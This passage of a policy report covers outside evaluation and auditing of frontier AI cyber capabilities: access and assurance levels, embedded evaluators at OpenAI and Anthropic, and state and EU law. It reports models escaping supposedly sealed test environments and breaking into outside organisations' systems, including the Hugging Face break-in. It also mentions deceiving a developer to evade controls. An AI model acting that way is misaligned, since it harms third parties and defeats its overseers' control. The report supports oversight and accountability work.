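AISI also asks for the developer's internal results to calibrate its own. An evaluator that has seen those results could keep adjusting its harness until the two scores agree. AISI partly guards against this by reviewing and approving its methods and a draft of its report before it starts work on the model. An evaluator could reduce the risk further by finishing its own tests before looking at the developer's scores.

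The developer also has to accept that it can't see everything the evaluator does. AISI wants guarantees that developers won't log its tests, because a developer that kept the logs could train its next model on the tasks, even by accident, and contaminate the test.

### Three levels of access

Charnock and colleagues sort access into three levels, each of which includes the one before.

| Level | What the evaluator can do with the model | What the developer discloses | Time |
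|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Query it before release, read its reasoning and use versions without safeguards | The model's instructions and tools, sensitive topics in its training data, how well its safeguards perform, and statements about internal test results | At least 20 business days |
| AL2 | Fine-tune it and see the probability it assigns to each token | Detailed descriptions of internal test methods | At least 20 business days |
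| AL3 | Inspect and alter its internal calculations | Full internal reports and transcripts, and a detailed breakdown of the training data | More than 20 business days |

The access that developers gave outside evaluators as of January 2026 didn't fit any one level. Developers had at various times allowed fine-tuning, revealed token probabilities and given AISI and CAISI details of their safeguards, all of which belong to AL2. But they often gave evaluators less time than AL1 requires. Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator that had tried AL3 methods on a closed model.

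The weakest kind of access evaluators have may limit how useful their results are. A team with five days, for example, can do little with permission to fine-tune a model, because it has to prepare training examples, run the training and then repeat its tests.

The access level an evaluator needs also depends on the claim being tested. AL1 may be enough to show that a model is above a cyber threshold. The case for AL2 is stronger when the claim is that the model is below the threshold, because fine-tuning can reveal abilities that ordinary prompting misses. Charnock and colleagues consider AL2 clearly feasible for developers and suggest it for releases with a significant jump in capability. Astra's results seem to show such a jump.

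### Four levels of assurance

Readers can't judge how far to trust a conclusion from the evaluator's access alone. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which grade an audit by how much the auditor verifies directly rather than takes on trust. The audit covers the company's decisions as well as its models.

| Level | Length and cost | What the auditor does | What it could still miss | Feasible, as estimated in January 2026 |
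|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months, $300,000–$600,000 | Tests one system and reviews some internal documents, but relies heavily on the company's statements | Differences between documents and practice, or any deliberate concealment | Already |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months, $1 million or more | Repeats a sample of the company's tests, reads records of decisions and interviews staff in several departments | Hidden systems and sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026 |
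| AAL-3, high | Several years, several million dollars a year | Examines any system or decision it chooses and monitors the company continuously | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous, several million dollars a year | Inspects sites at short notice and verifies the hardware | Entirely new ways to evade detection | Possibly late 2027 |

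For cyber thresholds, the step from AAL-1 to AAL-2 would make the most difference. An AAL-1 auditor might report that in three weeks it found no evidence that a model could reliably assist with novel cyberattacks. An AAL-2 auditor could report that it had reproduced the developer's capability tests and confirmed that the developer followed its release rules. An AAL-2 audit could have established when OpenAI set its pass marks for GPT-5.3-Codex, and whether Astra's development ever continued without a Critical standard in place.

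Most outside cyber evaluations published in 2026 are not audits in this sense. Zero Energy was a demanding test of Astra but couldn't show whether OpenAI had followed its own framework. Brundage and colleagues count METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the first AAL-1 audits. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

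They also warn that an accurate audit of one model can still give a wrong picture of the company. A developer has many versions in use at once, including internal ones with wider permissions than the public product. One of the models that broke into Hugging Face was unreleased and unmonitored, so even a flawless audit of the public product would have missed it.

The paper's many co-authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, a non-profit that studies AI behaviour. All three organisations could gain work and influence if auditing spreads. Developers might reasonably want a second opinion on how much of a burden the proposal would be, though the organisations' potential gain isn't a reason to reject it.

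### The case for limits

The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, argues in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) that evaluators should receive "only the minimum information necessary". It particularly wants to protect training data and model weights. It also thinks evaluators should prove they can handle sensitive material before receiving any, and notes that few organisations can do rigorous and secure work. Outside evaluators' methods vary in quality, and repeating a developer's tests in full takes a lot of time and computing power.

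Charnock and colleagues also warn that someone who can see token probabilities may be able to work out a model's size and parts of its design. They add that a malicious evaluator could use a model without safeguards to carry out a cyberattack, and that evaluators who work for several developers may unintentionally pass know-how from one to another.

Brundage and colleagues argue that most of these risks have familiar remedies. An evaluator can use the model through an API or at the developer's offices, so the weights never leave the developer's control. Temporary accounts, activity logs and non-disclosure agreements limit what an evaluator can take away. They also point out that companies already show sensitive information to financial auditors and potential buyers under similar rules.

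These remedies work better against theft than against the spread of know-how, because people remember what they learn. The objection about cost is weaker, at least for the largest developers. Tom's Guide reports that Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years, or about $200 million a year. A $1 million AAL-2 audit would cost about 0.5% of Anthropic's annual investment.

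Delay is a more serious drawback. The model may change in twenty business days (four weeks), so the evaluator could end up with results for a version that nobody will use. AISI has considered doing most of its testing on an earlier, similar model, but says it is an open question how similar the two must be.

The Forum says that it becomes helpful for outsiders to repeat a developer's tests when a model falls just below a dangerous threshold. GPT-5.2-Codex apparently did so on CVE-Bench, so by the industry's own reasoning an outsider should have repeated that test.

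### When the test itself does harm

In 2026, models reached real organisations' systems during tests run by or with outside evaluators, including Irregular and AISI. AISI's incident happened during a routine capability test in July. According to Tom's Guide, Anthropic also disclosed that Claude models had got out of supposedly sealed cyber test environments, onto the open internet and into outside organisations' systems.

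These cases strengthen the developers' argument about security, but for a reason they don't usually give. The Forum worries that evaluators will leak or misuse what they see. In these incidents the danger came from the model itself, which a non-disclosure agreement does not address. The cases don't show that outsiders are less careful than developers, because the Hugging Face break-in began in OpenAI's own test.

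Some later tests were more isolated. AISI's follow-up test simulated everything outside the model, and Irregular tested Astra without access to the public internet. Isolation protects bystanders but can make the result less accurate. Real attackers have internet access, and so did Astra in the exercise that OpenAI's own experts ran. An evaluator can copy useful tools and documents into a sealed environment, but the model may still fail because it lacks something nobody thought to copy.

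The incidents also created demand for a different kind of access. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, documented the Hugging Face break-in, and by October METR was investigating Anthropic's incidents. METR proposes reading transcripts, interviewing employees and studying the training conditions that might have encouraged the behaviour, most of which an evaluator can't do through an API.

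Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) claims that tests of a model's final version could not have caught incidents like the one at Hugging Face, which arose earlier in development. That is a fair point about the unreleased model, but it is less clearly true of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had already released. A suitable test of Sol's final version might have exposed the same tendency, much as AISI's test did by accident.

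Apollo's argument also applies to thresholds. A company's duties for a Critical model start during development, so an evaluator who arrives shortly before release is too late to see whether the company noticed the capability in time.

### Evaluators inside the companies

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to embed independent evaluators with access like an employee's. Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI. Later that month, both companies signed a voluntary White House accord that included a commitment to work with outside auditors or evaluators.

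Anthropic announced in October that it had started to give METR this access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and Accenture as evaluators. OpenAI followed on 16 November with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*).

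The two best-documented arrangements, METR's and Apollo Research's, differ most in how freely evaluators can talk to staff. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* describes METR's terms. Apollo's terms come from its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), its public statements quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), and Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

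| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people, for four months |
| Access | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk evaluators have, but not customer data, protected exchanges with lawyers or, in most cases, model architecture | Selected models, including unreleased ones, with relevant training data, test results and monitoring records |
| Conversations with staff | Anthropic encourages employees to treat the team like colleagues | Free with approved employees. If others make contact, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive discussion |
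| Publication | Anthropic has no veto and can require redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
| Right to describe limits | METR can say publicly that it considers the redactions excessive | Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions |

Anthropic compares its arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators place examiners inside large banks, and concedes that the comparison is imperfect. The biggest difference is probably that a bank can't ask its examiners to leave. Anthropic withholds the model architecture because METR's staff may also work for other companies, but says it will generally try to share the architecture when there is a strong enough reason.

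Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo verifies it independently. Suppose an employee told Apollo that a team had rerun a test until the model scored below the pass mark. If OpenAI declined to confirm this and Apollo found no record of it, Apollo could report only that OpenAI had declined and how that limited Apollo's conclusions. This rule protects OpenAI against false rumours, but it also gives the company a good deal of control over the evidence least likely to be written down.

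Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It also said that assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list.

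In October, OpenAI dismissed three people for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them believe they lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Whoever is right, the dismissals give other staff a reason to be cautious about talking to evaluators.

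Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, praises OpenAI's choice of partners but concludes that the programme falls short of Altman's pledge. He notes that OpenAI linked the programme to the White House accord and did not mention Altman's stronger pledge. He also thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work. OpenAI supports this reading by naming its own researchers as the main audience for Goodfire's findings, although Goodfire will publish some of them. But Goodfire's access to the models' internals is the kind that Charnock and colleagues classify as AL3, which no outsider was known to have had in January.

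On the assurance scale, METR's position at Anthropic looks closest to AAL-2, if the work lasts for months and METR can check Anthropic's claims against the company's records. Apollo has the time and some of the documents that AAL-2 requires, but only for a few specified claims. Transluce's project lasts six weeks, which is nearer to AAL-1. None of them reaches AAL-3, where auditors can investigate anything they choose. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) cautions that such work may achieve little if the findings have little influence on developers' decisions. It is too early to tell whether they will have more.

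None of OpenAI's four assessors is assigned to check whether a model has High or Critical cyber capability. The first phase covers alignment and safeguards. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, METR will focus on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. METR can comment more widely on Anthropic's risks and practices, but Anthropic's main safety policy has no cyber threshold to check.

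Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the assignment closest to what a cyber threshold needs, a review of how well OpenAI's internal alignment tests capture behaviour such as deception. If OpenAI let an evaluator review its cyber tests in the same way and publish the result, outsiders could learn whether the company had set the pass marks before it saw the scores.

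## What does the law require developers to show?

The law mostly requires developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and describe their results honestly. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 all let the developer decide how capable a model must be before it needs stronger safeguards. The Code of Practice for the EU's AI Act also expects outside evaluators to test the most capable models. Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028.

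| | EU AI Act and Code | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, but January 2028 for frameworks and audits |
| Safety framework | Code signatories send one to the EU's AI Office | Public | Public and "in detail" | Public |
| Duty to follow it | Yes, for signatories | Yes | Yes | Yes |
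| Report on each model | To the AI Office, for signatories | Public summary of risk assessments | Public summary of risk assessments | Public summary of risk assessments, readable by software |
| False or misleading statements | Fines for misleading the Commission | Banned, unless reasonable and in good faith | Same as California | Same as California |
| Outside test of the model | Yes under the Code, with exceptions | No | No | No |
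| Independent audit | No | No | No | Every year |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York |

Only the EU and California rules were in force when OpenAI rated GPT-5.3-Codex and Astra.

### What California asks for

SB 53's main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. *California SB 53 September 2025* (AGORA, 2025) requires each such developer's framework to describe how it sets and assesses capability thresholds, applies safeguards, uses outside assessors and manages risks from using its models internally. The law doesn't specify what these practices should be, so a company that rarely uses outside assessors could apparently comply by saying so.

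When the company releases a model, it must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, the results and how far outside evaluators took part. It can do this in a system card. The law does not specifically require it to report pass marks, token budgets or the number of attempts, so OpenAI's card for GPT-5.3-Codex could satisfy this duty even if it left out its cyber cutoffs. The company may redact trade secrets and security details, but it must explain the redactions as far as it safely can and keep the unredacted version for five years.

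The law bans any materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, which seems to cover exaggeration as well as understatement. In principle, a developer could break the law by advertising a danger that its tests don't support.

The law's definition of catastrophic risk is much narrower for cyber than for weapons. A model that gives expert-level help with a biological weapon can pose a catastrophic risk even if people direct every step. A cyberattack counts only if the model acts with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". If a criminal gang used a model to write exploits and supervised it throughout an attack on a hospital network, the attack would fall outside this clause even if more than 50 people died. New York and Illinois use the same wording.

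Amazon's and Microsoft's cyber thresholds depend on how much a model helps people carry out attacks, a danger that SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk largely omits. The omission could also weaken enforcement, because the law defines a framework as a set of protocols for managing catastrophic risk. A developer might therefore argue that its promises about models that help human attackers fall outside the framework the state can enforce.

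SB 53's duty to report incidents has a similar gap. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, but most of the definition requires death, injury or harm from a catastrophic risk. Without such harm, an incident counts only if a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. OpenAI probably had no duty to report the Hugging Face break-in unless it met that description, and a model can break into another company without deceiving its own developer.

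### New York's power to ask for more

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* closely follows SB 53. It shortens the deadline for reporting incidents to 72 hours and requires developers to describe their frameworks "in detail", although it doesn't define how much detail is enough.

The more important difference may be a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, which can write rules to implement the act and consider additional reporting or publication requirements. The office could perhaps make developers publish their pass marks, or file them with it before testing. California's legislature removed from SB 53 a narrower power that would have let the Attorney General adjust which developers the law covers.

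Both states also considered mandatory audits but dropped them. According to a California Assembly analysis, legislators removed SB 53's independent audit requirement, which was planned to start in 2030, to address opponents' concerns. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the original RAISE bill would have required large developers to hire third-party auditors.

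### What an Illinois auditor will examine

Illinois kept the requirement. *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), by the law firm Cooley, presents the act as a shift from disclosure to independent verification. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), by the law firm Skadden, notes that the delay until 2028 gives developers time to build compliance programmes.

The engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a late draft of the bill, requires the auditor to report whether the developer has "substantially complied" with its duties, including the duty to follow its own framework. The report must describe any material deviations and the reasons for them, and assess the developer's internal controls in detail.

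An audit of this kind could have shown whether Astra's development ever continued without a Critical standard. It would have covered when OpenAI chose its pass marks only if the framework or another part of the law required OpenAI to choose them in advance.

The auditor doesn't have to test the model. The bill gives it access to all "materials" reasonably necessary for the audit, but doesn't mention access to the model itself. If a framework leaves "hardened" undefined, the auditor may be able to confirm only that the designated people made the decision after reading the required reports. A developer could therefore pass the audit even if a better harness would have shown that its model was above the threshold.

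The bill bars the developer and auditor from having a financial interest in each other and bars payment that depends on the audit's result. It doesn't limit how much of an auditor's income can come from one client. It is unclear whether a joint business group, like the one Accenture runs with Anthropic, would count as a financial interest.

The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days. The state receives the same redacted copy, so the Attorney General may not initially see all the evidence behind a finding.

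### California's voluntary auditors

In September 2026, California's governor signed two laws on AI auditing, AB 1405 and SB 813. CIO Dive reports that AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) lists the bill as passed on 9 September, the day the governor approved SB 813.

SB 813 concerns "independent verification organizations", auditors that the state recognises as experts in assessing AI risks. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a state agency must publish its criteria for recognising them by January 2028, covering technical expertise, conflicts of interest and control by the company being assessed. An auditor may charge that company market rates, but can't accept a fee that depends on the result.

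Developers do not have to hire one of these auditors. *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, a press release from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, calls the arrangement a "voluntary flexible framework". An earlier version of the bill included plans for state-written safety standards. The industry group BSA welcomed the August amendments that removed them, but still considered a state framework for auditors premature.

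Developers may still have a reason to volunteer for an audit. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit that meets the recognised standards will be relevant evidence, though not conclusive. A developer that expects lawsuits might therefore pay for one to show that it took reasonable care.

### The EU can test the model itself

The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to evaluate them, including with adversarial tests, and to reduce the risks they find. It presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's figure. Developers can demonstrate compliance by following the voluntary Code of Practice, and those that don't sign it must demonstrate compliance by other means.

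The Code lists cyber offence as one of four risks that signatories must always assess. This risk includes models that make attacks easier for people as well as models that automate attacks, so it covers the human-supervised attacks that the American definitions omit.

Signatories to the Code normally define risk tiers based on capability. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be above the model's current level. Astra has already reached Critical, OpenAI's highest cyber level, so OpenAI would need either a higher tier or another way to decide what risk is acceptable. The Code allows other ways when tiers are unsuitable.

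The Code also requires independent outside evaluation, with two main exceptions. A signatory can skip it if the new model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process, or if an early search finds no qualified evaluator. In the second case, the signatory must allow for the extra uncertainty.

The second exception is reasonable while so few evaluators can do this work. The first is harder to rely on because the developer makes the comparison. A developer that underestimates a new model's cyber skills may wrongly conclude that the model qualifies, and then the outside evaluator who could have caught the mistake never tests it.

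When an outside evaluation takes place, the Code requires "appropriate" access. Charnock and colleagues point out that this could mean best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative, and that the Code doesn't specify when each applies. They match each of their three access levels to one of these standards.

The European Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026, about a month before Astra's release. It can demand documents and access to a model, evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so, and order a company to restrict or withdraw it. These powers could address a threshold claim more directly than an Illinois audit, because the Commission can check the model's capability as well as the company's documents. However, the Commission decides whether to use them, while the Illinois audit happens every year.

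### The White House accord

The accord that OpenAI, Anthropic and four other companies signed at the White House on 29 September 2026 is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee.

The auditor would presumably mainly examine those internal controls, such as whether a company has procedures for managing dangerous models and whether staff follow them. That would resemble the Illinois audit more than AISI's tests of Astra. A company that ignored the accord would risk embarrassment but could not be fined under it.

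### Holding a developer to its own words

The American laws come close to making a company's safety framework legally binding, but the company still writes the framework. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project told Nolan that SB 53 sets a very low minimum standard. In his view, a company basically has to adopt a safety plan of its choice, be honest about it and change it when necessary.

Vague wording makes that plan hard to enforce. To prove that OpenAI should have rated a model Critical earlier, California would have to persuade a court that the model could defeat "many hardened real world critical systems". OpenAI could dispute the meaning of almost every word in that phrase. The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex's misalignment safeguards centered on similar problems with the framework's wording.

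SB 53 has a good-faith exception for statements but none for failing to follow a framework, so ambiguity in a framework isn't a complete defence. If a court decided that OpenAI's framework clearly required a safeguard, OpenAI could be liable for omitting it even if it had sincerely read the text differently. Its sincerity might still affect the size of the penalty.

A developer that makes a precise promise also takes a greater legal risk. Suppose one company's framework promises to halt development when a model solves half of a set of eight-hour hacking tasks. Another's promises "appropriate safeguards" if a model provides "significant" help to attackers. Both companies then build models that solve 55% of the tasks and continue development under the same safeguards, so the public faces the same danger from each. The first company has broken its framework, but the second can argue that its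 safeguards were appropriate.

Companies can also separate their legal commitments from their voluntary ones. OpenAI and Anthropic both have compliance frameworks alongside their main safety policies. A company could put cautious minimum commitments in its compliance framework and more ambitious ones in its safety policy. If it broke a promise that appeared only in the safety policy, the state might have to rely on the ban on misleading statements, which does have the good-faith exception.

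The size of the penalties limits this incentive to be vague. The fine for a first violation is at most $1 million, roughly the minimum that Brundage and colleagues estimate for one moderately thorough audit. A fine that small gives a frontier developer little reason to make its framework vaguer, but also little reason to follow it. Developers may worry more about bad publicity and evidence that other plaintiffs could use.

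A developer can also lawfully loosen its threshold. SB 53 gives it 30 days to publish a material change to its framework, along with a justification. The developer could apparently change the framework, release a model under the new version and publish that version a few weeks later. It would have to publish the model's report at release, but outsiders might not yet know which rules the developer had followed.

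Much of the evidence is inside the company, so enforcement may depend on employees. SB 53 protects staff responsible for assessing serious risks if they report a violation to the Attorney General, a federal authority or certain colleagues. The list does not include outside evaluators, so an employee who told one, such as Apollo Research, that a team had rerun an unfavourable test would not clearly have the same protection.

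### Would a threshold written into law work better?

A legislature could define a dangerous cyber capability itself, but the definition might soon be out of date. For example, a legal threshold of 50% on CVE-Bench would have been far beyond any model in March 2025, but useless for distinguishing between the best models less than a year later.

Legislation changes more slowly than models' cyber capabilities. California enacted SB 53 in September 2025, and the first official review of the law's definitions is due by January 2027. If the length of cyber tasks that models can complete kept doubling every 4.7 months, as AISI estimates, it would grow about ninefold in those 15 months.

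The review may not help with capability thresholds. The Office of Governor Gavin Newsom (2025) described it as an annual recommendation of appropriate updates to the law, but the statute calls for recommendations on three definitions, which concern the models and companies the law covers. These don't include the narrow definition of a catastrophic cyberattack.

A fixed threshold could also do harm if legislators chose the wrong test. Developers might train their models to score below the threshold, or restrict defenders' access to a model that was good only at the test's puzzles. These are strong reasons to let developers and specialists choose the tests.

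Those reasons do less to justify letting a developer leave its threshold vague. A law could let the developer set the number but require it to define its terms, choose a pass mark before testing and file both with a regulator. The developer could raise or lower the mark for the next model as tests improved. The EU Code's requirement for measurable tiers is a step in this direction, and New York's office might be able to add a filing requirement by regulation.

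### An untested duty

The Midas Project's complaint remains the clearest public attempt to enforce a framework's cyber provisions, and later coverage has reported no ruling on it. OpenAI had already placed GPT-5.3-Codex above the High threshold, so the complaint was not about whether a developer had rated a model too low. A ruling would mainly have settled which safeguards a model rated High needed.

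California's November lawsuit against OpenAI may not test a threshold claim either. If press accounts of the suit are complete, the Attorney General does not need to prove that Astra or any other model crossed a threshold to argue that OpenAI endangered the public. The remedies he wants could still cost the company far more than SB 53's maximum fine.
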